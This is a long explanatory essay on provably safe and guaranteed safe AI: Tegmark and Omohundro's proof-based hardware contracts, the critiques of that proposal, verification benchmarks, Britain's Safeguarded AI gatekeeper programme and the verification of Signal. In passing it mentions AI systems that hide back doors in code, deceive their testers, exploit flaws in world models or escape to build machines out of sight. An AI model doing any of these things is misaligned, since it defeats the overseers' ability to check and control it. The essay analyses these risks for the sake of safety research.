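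Their policies were narrow. In one example, a program could read two particular words of memory and could change the second only if the first wasn't zero. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extend the method from memory addresses to physical actions.

They call the device that would do this a provable contract, meaning secure hardware that checks a rule before it allows an action. For example, a drone's motors might start only after a tamper-resistant chip had approved the flight. A provable meta-contract controls how people create or change other contracts, for instance by requiring a vote. They suggest that the highest meta-contract might encode "basic human values", which is far more ambitious than the other examples because nobody has a formal definition of those values.

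### From a learned skill to a running program

The process has six steps:

1. An AI system discovers how to do a task, usually by training a neural network.
2. People write the specification, with AI helping them to notice what they have left out.
3. AI writes an ordinary program for the task, either directly or by extracting what the network learned.
4. AI writes a proof that the program meets the specification.
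5. A small checker, which people wrote and understand, accepts or rejects the proof.
6. The hardware runs the program only if the checker accepted the proof.

People have to trust the specification, but not the AI that writes the program and the proof. If the specification rules out back doors and the AI hides one in the program, no valid proof will exist. But an AI that helped to write the specification could steer people away from an important requirement.

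The first step, training a neural network, requires running the network before anyone has proved anything about it, so chips that ran only proved code couldn't train one. Regulators would have to exempt some chips, or somebody would have to prove that nothing harmful could escape from the training run.

### Why checking is easier than finding

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. To check the proof, a program only has to go down the list and confirm that each statement meets this condition. Tegmark and Omohundro pointed to a 300-line program that can check proofs from across mathematics written in a language called Metamath.

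Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. With ten possible moves at each step, a 40-step proof is one of 10^40 candidates, but checking it takes only 40 steps. Correctly guessing a statement that the proof must pass through halfway splits the search into two searches of 10^20 candidates each, or 2 × 10^20 in total. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped language models would supply these halfway statements, since good programmers already have informal reasons for believing that each part of their code works. AI has become much better at finding proofs since then, so this part of their forecast has held up well.

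A checker can also contain mistakes. Metamath reduces this risk by routinely checking its main collection of proofs with five programs, written independently in five programming languages. But a checker of this kind only establishes that a mathematical statement follows from its axioms. Someone also has to translate "this program is safe on this chip" into such a statement, which requires a formal description of the programming language and the chip. People have to trust that description as well, and it can be much longer than 300 lines.

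### A small program, from specification to proof

The guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, shows how this works with a program that computes absolute values. The program takes a whole number *x* and returns *y*, which is −*x* if *x* is negative and *x* otherwise, so both 3 and −3 give 3.

A programmer might first specify only that *y* ≥ 0. The prover accepts the program, but it would also accept one that always returned 0. A better specification is that *y* ≥ 0 and that *y* equals either *x* or −*x*. To show that the program meets it, the prover has to establish two things for every whole number *x*:

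- if *x* < 0, then −*x* ≥ 0, and −*x* equals *x* or −*x*;
- if *x* ≥ 0, then *x* ≥ 0, and *x* equals *x* or −*x*.

These statements are the proof obligation. Both follow from basic arithmetic, and together they cover infinitely many inputs, which testing could not do. The program that always returns 0 now fails, because for *x* = 3 the answer must be 3 or −3.

The proof assumes that whole numbers have no size limit, as in Dafny. In many other languages, a whole number must fit into 64 bits, which allows values from −2^63 to 2^63 − 1. The lowest value has no positive counterpart in that range, so the same program typically returns a negative number for it.

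Experts have made mistakes of this kind. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described his shock at learning that a standard search program contained a bug, although the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved it correct in a well-known textbook. The program found the middle of a list by adding two positions and halving the sum. Bentley's proof held for ordinary arithmetic, but in a very long list the sum could be too large for the computer to store as an integer.

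### Stopping a virus at every stage

The main example in the 2023 paper is a terrorist group that uses AGI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make it, spreads it with drones and publicises the attack with social media bots. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that provable contracts could stop the group at every stage. Each contract would need its own specification:

| Place | What the contract enforces | What people would have to specify |
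|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | It sells only chips with built-in safety checks | What the checks must do and what tampering they must withstand |
| Data centre | It runs only certified AI programs | What a certified program may do |
| Design software | It produces only designs that are provably safe for people | Which molecules harm people |
| DNA synthesiser | It makes only DNA with a proof of safety | Which sequences are dangerous |
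| Drone | It flies only with a proof of safety | Which routes and loads are safe, and how sensors can tell |
| Social network | It blocks armies of bots by requiring proof of humanness | Who counts as the author when a person posts an AI's words |

DNA synthesis is a good test of the proposal because governments have already tried to write a rule for screening orders. Guidance from ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, recommends that suppliers check every stretch of 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA. The rule "No stretch of the product may match an entry on this list" is easy to write formally, and someone could plausibly prove that a machine's software obeys it.

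But the guidance defines a sequence of concern as any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, whether or not it comes from a regulated organism. No list captures every sequence that fits this biological definition, and a proof can't supply the missing knowledge. A published answer from the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University lists some advances that would inform a broader definition, including better ways to recognise sequences that do the same thing as a known danger and better predictions for sequences nobody has seen before.

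Screening rules also change. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* made buying from suppliers that screen orders a condition of federal funding for life sciences research, but an executive order in May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace it. Synthesisers with a rule built into their hardware would need a secure way to receive the new version, which is the purpose of a meta-contract. Anyone who could corrupt the update could make the machines follow a bad rule, and the proof that they comply with their rule would still hold.

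Several imperfect barriers could still be worth having. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But the failures wouldn't be independent if all the machines used the same checking chip and an attacker found a flaw in it.

### Is it the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro also argued that nothing weaker would do. Their argument has five steps:

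1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A model is any situation in which the axioms hold.
2. Even the largest computer has only finitely many states.
3. So if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
4. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way, and a hostile one will use it.
5. So people need technology that has a proof of safety.

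Gödel's completeness theorem is correct, and it is different from his incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove. But if "the lock stays shut" can't be proved from the axioms, the completeness theorem implies only that the lock opens in some situation consistent with them. The real lock might still stay shut because of a fact the axioms leave out.

A computer has finitely many states, so if the axioms describe exactly how each state leads to the next, someone could in principle follow every possible sequence and see whether it ever reaches a dangerous state. In practice this is hopeless for all but the smallest machines. One kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A well-designed program may have a short proof of safety, but there may be other safe programs whose proofs are all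 too long for anyone to find.

A failed search for a proof is weak evidence of danger. The guide to Dafny gives two main reasons why its prover rejects a program: the program may not meet its specification, or the prover may be unable to show that it does. It can be difficult to tell which reason applies. A rule that bans all unproved software would be cautious, but it would also ban some safe software, and how much depends on how good the provers are.

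The claim that a strong adversary will find the flaw is also overstated. A lock that opens with a secret 256-bit key is a counterexample. Nobody can prove that an intruder won't get in, because the intruder might guess the key. But there are about 10^77 possible keys, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need around 10^59 seconds to try them all. Intelligence doesn't help with guessing a truly random number. People can reasonably rely on such a lock even though it isn't absolutely safe. They could instead try to prove that the chance of a break-in is tiny, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves listed proofs about probabilities as a research goal.

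The proposal is weakest in connecting the proof to the physical world. Necula and Lee deliberately left their processor's timing and memory cache out of its formal description because neither mattered for the task. In 2018 other researchers showed that attackers could use these features of ordinary processors to steal secret data. Tegmark and Omohundro knew hardware was a problem. They described a malicious chip design with a hidden component that slowly stores charge and eventually opens a back door, and called for formal models of tampering and sensors. But a sensor can detect only the kinds of tampering its designers thought of.

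They also repeated a story that the launch code for American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years, which the US Air Force has denied. If the story is true, a proof that the missiles could not be launched without the correct code would have been valid but nearly useless.

The argument does support the narrower conclusion that a guarantee against every attack, including those nobody has imagined, requires something like a proof, because tests cover only the cases people try. But Tegmark and Omohundro went further and called their approach probably the only way to avoid existential risk. People accept many technologies without a guarantee, and can also avoid the risk from AGI by not building it, as Tegmark has urged for superintelligence.

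### Approval on the model of medicines

Tegmark and Omohundro compared their policy to the approval of medicines. Just as a drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it sells a new drug, an AI company would have to show that a potentially harmful system met agreed standards. Governments would enforce this through hardware, by requiring makers of powerful chips to ensure that their products couldn't run code without a proof of compliance, so a company couldn't ignore the rule and just pay a fine.

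In a talk that December, Tegmark said AGI without provable safety bounds, or "quantitative safety bounds at least", should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without any figures on side effects.

The comparison with medicines supports quantitative bounds better than proofs, because regulators approve medicines on statistical evidence. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a side effect, the regulator can be about 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than one patient in a thousand. A similar trial of superintelligence would be much less informative. One failure might be catastrophic, and, as Häggström pointed out, the system might deceive its testers. These are good reasons to demand stronger evidence for AI than for drugs, but they don't show that anyone can supply it.

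Some of the rules in the 2023 paper are much easier to specify than "do no harm" because they don't require a definition of harm. An AI program could have an expiry date, or a chip could work only in certain places. A chip could also stop working without a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. The paper credits this idea to Aguirre, who later used it in his plan for limiting computing power. Such a system would give enormous power to whoever issues the tokens. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode about the paper, *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023), included the risk of totalitarianism among its topics.

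The system would be expensive. Tegmark and Omohundro asked whether survival was worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. The world economy produces about $105 trillion a year. Even $50 trillion could be worth paying if the system worked and nothing cheaper did.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Eight months later, Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers, including Bengio and Russell, in a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). It described a family of methods that each have three parts. A world model predicts what the AI's actions will do, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier works out how well the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

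For a DNA synthesiser, the world model would describe how molecules cause disease. The specification might set a maximum acceptable risk, and the verifier would calculate an upper limit on the risk of each order. Formally, π is the AI's policy for choosing actions, *m* is the world model, and the specification ψ gives a number ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1, such as the probability of avoiding harm. The verifier calculates or estimates that number, and people decide which values to allow.

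The 2023 paper would mostly replace neural networks with ordinary software, but Dalrymple and colleagues allow the AI to remain a network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check its output before it takes effect. They suggest that a readable description of the world might be easier to get than a readable version of the AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

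They also replaced the choice between proof and no proof with three scales:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | None | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want in every context |
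| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, which at a minimum shows how much of the space of possible situations remains unchecked. Their definition also admits weaker results, such as an estimate that approaches the right answer as the computer runs for longer. That estimate may still be wrong when someone has to decide whether to use the AI, because the computer can only have run for a finite time.

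Dalrymple and colleagues were also more explicit about errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an AI that provably obeys the specification in the model will obey it for *n* steps in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37 per cent after 1,000 steps, which an AI acting once a second would take in 17 minutes. To guarantee a 99.9 per cent chance that this AI obeys the specification for a year, ε would have to be about one in 30 billion.

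Even that calculation needs a reliable upper limit on ε. An AI that searches for the best plan may favor situations where the model is wrong, since a plan can look excellent because the model has overlooked its harm. The error rate in the situations the AI chooses could then not be inferred from a low error rate in ordinary situations.

Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to verify that a system is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the laws of physics alone don't determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Human behaviour is even harder to model, so they suggest that the verifier could consider every behaviour in a broad range without predicting which one will occur. A self-driving car, for example, would have to be safe whichever way a pedestrian stepped. This would give a strong guarantee, but the car might be unable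 to drive past a crowded pavement.

They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI able to carry out a dangerous plan reliably must itself be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan, which may take a much more complete model than an attacker needs to find one that works. The AI's own model might also be encoded in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

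They recommend using testing and other less demanding measures while research on guarantees continues. They also think verified sensors, remote off switches and limits on where a chip can run would be useful even if nobody ever manages to model the whole world or define harm.

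## Objections to provable safety and what has been built since

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a long critique of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal and of the guaranteed safe AI framework. He noted that nobody sells a drone with a proof that it can't injure anyone, or a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it can't make smallpox. Such proofs would be worth a fortune, he argued, so if they were even remotely practical, some would already exist.

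The absence could also mean that proofs of every kind took too much work. AI has made them far easier to write since 2024, and engineers have used them to verify more software, but nobody has proved that a drone or synthesiser is harmless. Two years is a short time, but this suggests that the amount of work wasn't the only obstacle.

### Dickson's objections

Dickson used the landing of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 to show what formal verification can do. Engineers used a verification tool to make sure that bugs in the landing software wouldn't cause it to fail. They proved nothing about the Martian atmosphere or a faulty transistor. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

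A proof works on symbols and fixed rules, so proving anything about the world requires first describing it in those terms. Dickson argued that nobody can do this for biology. In 2022 researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes of one deliberately simple cell, which was about the most the field could do. A human body has some 36 trillion cells. Even perfect rules would be useless without accurate starting data. When scientists at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would fill about 1.4 million petabytes.

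Dickson also doubted that buyers could rely on a proof that came with a machine. Anyone can check a mathematical proof at home, but the owner of a synthesiser also has to know that the machine matches the one in the proof, down to the wiring. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. He concluded that such guarantees would require intensive and continuous inspections.

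One defender complained that Dickson had made the task harder than it was. Proving that a synthesiser refuses to make certain known pathogens, one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, doesn't require simulating a human body. The reply is fair for that example, but Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted design software that produces only molecules that are provably safe for people, and Dickson's objection still applies to that.

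The same difficulty arises outside biology. Another participant in the debate, who supports proof-carrying code, asked how anyone could prove that a program's ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. People need a precise description of a program to prove that it does its job, but to prove that it damages nothing else, they also need a description of everything it might affect, including faults that nobody has found.

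### Omohundro's reply

Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He granted that how rarely formal methods are used is some evidence of serious obstacles, and that the change to provably safe technology could cause great hardship and deaths.

His main reply was that engineers can choose what they build. Programmers only have to verify the program they are writing, and they can write it in a way that makes the proof easier. They can do this even though no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, a result people often cite against verification.

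He also denied that the rules are missing. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known physics covers everything in ordinary life, at energies up to about 10^11 electronvolts. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts. Critics answered that nobody can calculate from these laws how water freezes, so engineers rely on measurements and on approximations that suit each job. Carroll and the critics could both be right, because a complete set of laws doesn't help much if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe.

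Sometimes a proof makes the calculation unnecessary. Omohundro's example was a weight on a spring. Suppose the weight has mass *m* and the spring pulls it back with a force *kx* when it is a distance *x* from its resting point. Its energy is

*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²,

where *v* is its speed. The energy changes at the rate *v*(*ma* + *kx*), where *a* is the acceleration, and Newton's law makes the part in brackets zero. So *E* stays constant, ½*kx*² can never exceed it, and the weight never moves further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting point. If *k* is 200 newtons per metre and *E* is one joule, the limit is 10 centimetres for ever, and nobody has to simulate a single swing.

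This is a good answer to the claim that every guarantee requires a full simulation. But the limit no longer holds if someone pushes the weight, and nobody knows of a comparably simple law for a brain or a large neural network.

When someone asked Omohundro whether he could prove that a system like a human brain would always act safely, he said his aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. He wanted software without security holes, cryptography that withstands mathematical attack, hardware that leaks no signals and social institutions that resist manipulation. Except for the social institutions, these goals are much more achievable than proving that a brain-like system would always act safely.

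It also does not cover an AI that escapes and builds its own machines somewhere out of sight, a problem Omohundro called potentially huge. His long-term design requires all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, so it depends on a worldwide political agreement as well as mathematics.

### The case against over-claiming

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs and has about a million users. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said he quite liked formal verification and wanted it as one method among several, but he objected to papers that claim too much for it.

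He first objected to the idea of proving properties of a neural network directly. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating those parameters as exact numbers would simplify the proof but make it irrelevant, because computers round numbers. In the standard 64-bit format, for instance, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 comes out as 0.

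Hatfield-Dodds thought the guaranteed safe AI framework had only moved the problem, because someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. But people who write down a formal model have to state their assumptions, so critics can attack each one, which is an advantage even if the final guarantee is weak. Hatfield-Dodds was harsher about requiring a proof that synthetic DNA is safe for people, saying such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

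He broadly favoured using AI to write verified software, as long as nobody treated it as a substitute for work on AI safety. He expected machine learning to keep outperforming ordinary programs at some tasks, so companies would go on using neural networks for them. This is a serious problem for Tegmark, who wants engineers to use networks for learning and then deploy only verified code. A company that followed Tegmark's advice would need verified code good enough to compete with rivals that deployed the network itself.

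### How often AI can write both the program and the proof

Tegmark and colleagues at MIT and his non-profit, the Beneficial AI Foundation, measured how well AI can write programs and prove them correct. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications, about half of them new. The researchers gave language models a specification and asked for a program and a proof that the program met it. If the checker rejected an answer, the model was given the error messages and tried again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

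One task was to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification required the result to be a valid binary number equal to the sum of the two inputs, but didn't mention carrying. The model had to find a method and prove that it works for numbers of any length.

The specifications were in three languages: Dafny; Verus, which verifies programs in the widely used language Rust; and Lean, which mathematicians also use to check proofs. After removing faulty tasks and setting aside a large group of Lean tasks with weaker specifications, Bursuc and colleagues got these results:

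| Language | Tasks | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus/Rust | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

People usually quote the last column, but someone who uses one model should expect the lower figures. Dafny's high score also comes with a weaker guarantee, because its proofs can ignore overflow errors that the model has to deal with in Verus.

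Models did better when someone had already written the program and they only had to complete the proof. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs, the best result from a single model rose rapidly, from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent about a year later. Several models combined reached 96 per cent.

Success rates are much lower when AI also has to write the specification. VeriContest, a 2026 benchmark, gives models programming-competition problems in plain language and asks for a specification, a Rust program and a proof. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time on one set of 687 problems. Their own system reached 7.8 per cent, though it had a different budget for attempts and repairs. The problems are harder than most in the 2025 benchmark, so having to write the specification accounts for only part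 of the drop.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Vempaty and colleagues describe a specification called MaxCorrect for a program meant to return the largest number in a list. It requires only that the answer be zero or more. A verifier therefore accepts a program that always returns 0, and the proof is valid because 0 ≥ 0, but given the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0 instead of 7.

A proper specification requires the answer to appear in the list and to be at least as large as every number in it. Without the first requirement, a program could return a million, and without the second, it could return 5.

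A specification can also be empty. Dafny automatically checks some properties, such as whether a program always finishes and never reads past the end of a list. If the programmer states no condition on the answer, Dafny can report success after checking only those properties. Contradictory assumptions also make a specification empty. For example, every program satisfies a specification that applies only to numbers that are both positive and negative, because no such numbers exist.

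Vempaty and colleagues found that a verifier often accepts programs without checking that their answers are correct. They reproduced an earlier system for writing Dafny programs, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and ran it ten times on each of 164 short exercises. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but about 95 per cent of the accepted programs stated no condition on the answer, and only 1.9 per cent referred to a separate specification. Most of the programs were right, since 93 per cent passed the ordinary tests, but the verifier's approval was not a good reason to believe so.

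Their own system rejects any program whose proof doesn't refer to a separate specification. Even so, 229 of the 1,545 fully verified programs it wrote for the competition problems failed hidden tests. The translation into Rust or the tests themselves may have caused some of these failures. A more direct check is whether the specification accepts answers known to be right and rejects answers known to be wrong. Of 1,316 programs that had passed both the verifier and the tests, only 535 also passed this check.

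The 2025 benchmark had a milder version of the problem. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of solved tasks by hand and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations.

Testing a specification with wrong answers takes little effort and catches many mistakes, but only if someone can think of wrong answers that expose its flaws. This is easy when the task is to find the largest number in a list. For a rule that a synthesiser must make nothing harmful, the answer that exposes the flaw might be a molecule that nobody has ever made.

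### How quickly AI has improved at proofs

Dickson had conceded that AI would probably help with proving theorems, and Omohundro expected it to reach doctoral level by 2026. Bursuc and colleagues describe rapid progress by August 2025. The best score on MiniF2F, a standard test of formal proof, had risen from 50 per cent in mid-2024 to 99.6 per cent. Seed-Prover, the system that achieved this score, also proved 78.1 per cent of a set of past mathematics olympiad problems. With a companion program for geometry, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

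Proofs about software are also getting faster to produce. A presentation by Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes a project to verify a safety checker for the programming language Move. The project took 27 working days with AI and would have taken an estimated five to six months without it.

These results support Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would make proofs easy to produce. They are much weaker evidence on whether anyone can specify safety. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: if *n* is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n*. Its proof is enormous, but it is clear what has to be proved. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI system not to harm people.

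Even short specifications for useful software can leave out something important. In another project, an AI system rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always recovers the original, for files smaller than a gigabyte. This guarantee is valuable, but a program that didn't make files smaller could also satisfy it.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

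The British government has also paid for research on the guaranteed safe AI approach. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI under David Dalrymple, the framework's lead author. Work began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

Dalrymple planned to place a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI system and the world. The gatekeeper would allow the AI's proposal, such as a way to balance an electricity grid, only if a proof showed that the risk stayed within an agreed limit. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the original aim was to demonstrate gatekeepers in important industries and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind them.

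In November 2025 ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably be developed without his help. He had already thought he would probably reject every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team, nearly a third of the total budget, to tools that would help people and AI write models, specifications and proofs.

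Another reason for changing course, according to Ammann, now the programme's director, was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall, which could protect the internet links that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use in place of dedicated wires.

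Verified software has a good record of resisting attack. In an American military research programme about a decade ago, professional attackers spent a long time trying to break into machines that used verified components, one of them a helicopter that could carry a crew. According to Ammann, the components withstood the attacks. They included seL4, the operating system core that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had used as an example in 2015.

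ARIA hasn't declared gatekeepers impossible, and Ammann hopes to move on to power grids and medical devices as the tools improve. But the change still matters for existential risk, because the gatekeeper was supposed to deal with a danger that a verified firewall can't. The firewall can keep a hostile AI out of a waterworks, but it can't control what the waterworks' own AI does with access its owners gave it.

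Ammann also lists one of Dickson's objections among the unsolved problems. A regulator who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in use.

### How far the verification of Signal has come

Signal is a messaging app whose encryption protects more than 100 million people. Tegmark predicted that it would be the first formally verified messaging app, and his foundation is working on verifying it. On 21 April 2026, the foundation, Signal and Lean FRO announced a joint project called Signal Shot (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). A tool called Aeneas translates Signal's Rust code into Lean, where people and AI can prove things about it. The first stage of Tegmark's plan covers the protocols, the rules two phones follow to agree on secret keys and keep changing them.

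Some of the work had begun earlier. Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified cryptography, helped Signal check models of a new protocol designed to resist quantum computers and supplied verified code for part of it, according to the company's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation has been verifying a cryptographic library used by Signal and the anonymity network Tor, as it describes in *Formally Verifying*.

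Google DeepMind verified much of Signal's core before Signal Shot had finished. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November 2026, presents proofs about the code that handles messages between two people. All nine authors work for Google. Among other things, they proved that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secure again after a break-in. The proofs are about the instructions the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the software that translated the Rust code into them.

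*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Wired report that the verification took four weeks and found no new flaws. A method that approved everything would also find no flaws, so the researchers tried it on older versions of Signal with known flaws. It identified the flaws and showed that those versions couldn't pass.

AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. People don't have to read the proof, because Lean checks it, but they do have to trust those 26,000 lines. That is about 1/250 the length of the proof, but far longer than the 300-line checker that Tegmark often mentions.

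EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a small test program built from Signal's code, not the whole library. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* adds that they exclude group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation, and attacks that infer secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes. If a phone generated predictable keys, an eavesdropper could read the messages even though every theorem was true. Signal therefore has a verified core for one-to-one chats, but Tegmark's verified messaging app doesn't exist yet.

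Other companies are doing similar work. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how Microsoft uses Aeneas and Lean to verify its own cryptographic library, with AI agents writing some of the proofs.

### Which claims hold up

| Claim | Status in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI can write long proofs quickly and cheaply | Achieved | Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof in a four-week project |
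| AI can help verify important parts of widely used software | Achieved | Google DeepMind verified Signal's core code for one-to-one messages |
| Verified software can become normal in power grids and other infrastructure | Plausible | Proofs are cheaper, but people still have to write good specifications and replace old systems |
| A DNA synthesiser can provably refuse a fixed list of sequences | Plausible | The rule is easy to state, but protecting the whole machine against tampering is much harder |
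| Engineers can replace the most capable neural networks with verified programs | Unsupported | Researchers have extracted complete programs only from very small networks |
| A proof can guarantee that a powerful AI system won't harm people | Unsupported | Nobody has an adequate definition of harm or a good enough model of the world |
| Provable safety is the only way to control AGI | Unsupported | The argument for it treats the lack of a proof as if it were a flaw that an attacker could find |

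A DNA synthesiser that refuses to make any sequence on a fixed list would be a good next project. Engineers would need to verify the screening software, how it receives new lists, and its connection to the chemistry. An independent team should then get several months to try to make a real machine produce something on the list, including by physically tampering with it.

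## Are physicists credible authorities on AI risk?

People often judge a warning about human extinction by who gives it, because they can't check it with software as they could a proof about Signal's code. When that person is a physicist, critics and defenders tend to mix up three questions: whether physicists know how AI systems work, whether anyone can be an expert on systems that nobody has built, and whether the speaker's identity should matter at all. Even someone who builds excellent AI may be bad at predicting where it will lead.

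### The critics who build AI

In February 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He thought the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away and that nobody could usefully work on it yet. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which printed the interview, the reporter, not Ng, calls Hawking and Musk unfamiliar with current technology. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham 2016) reports that Ng repeated the Mars comparison a year later.

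Ng's "hundreds of years" now looks much too long. In spring 2026 the AI experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. Ng also said in 2015 that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Two years later researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He may have been right that new algorithms were needed but overestimated how long they would take to develop.

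Useful work was also possible, as Christiano and others had shown by 2017 with their method of training AI systems on people's judgements. Stuart Russell replied to Ng that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, criticised Hawking and Rees in July 2017. In an interview excerpted in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), he said that "they don't work in AI themselves" and that people who work in the field know how hard it is to turn anything into a working product.

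Brooks was right about both men's careers. He thought outsiders saw a machine do one task well and assumed it had all the abilities of a person who could do that task. In an essay that autumn he gave the example of a program that could label a photograph of people playing Frisbee but could not say whether a person could eat one. Language models now answer such questions easily. His general warning still holds, because a system that can prove a theorem may be useless at folding laundry. More recently, in *The Myth Buster*, he complained that language models "don't know what's true". This is a good reason to distrust their unchecked answers, but it matters much less in mathematics, where a proof checker can reject mistakes.

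Musk got similar replies that summer after he told American governors that AI was the biggest risk to civilisation. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, called this alarmist in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. Most of the 300 researchers he had surveyed expected it to take at least another 50 years to build machines as smart as people. Etzioni (2017) wrote in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that Musk's view "confuses A.I. science with science fiction", though he accepted concerns about weapons, jobs and privacy.

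Etzioni had some evidence from a 2016 survey in which he asked fellows of the AAAI when they expected superintelligence. None of the 80 who answered expected it within ten years. They have been right so far, since AI in December 2026 doesn't outperform the best people in nearly every domain. But most of them chose "more than 25 years", and Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out in reply that expecting superintelligence to take that long isn't the same as thinking it harmless.

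Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, when nobody had invented one yet. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable, partly by investigating crashes. But the people LeCun was answering fear an accident that nobody would survive to investigate.

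In October 2024 LeCun also said that the leading AI models were less intelligent than a cat, because they lacked an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan. His claim about reasoning and planning has held up poorly, since AI systems now often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day, but his claim about the physical world has held up better.

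### The objection to ideology and money

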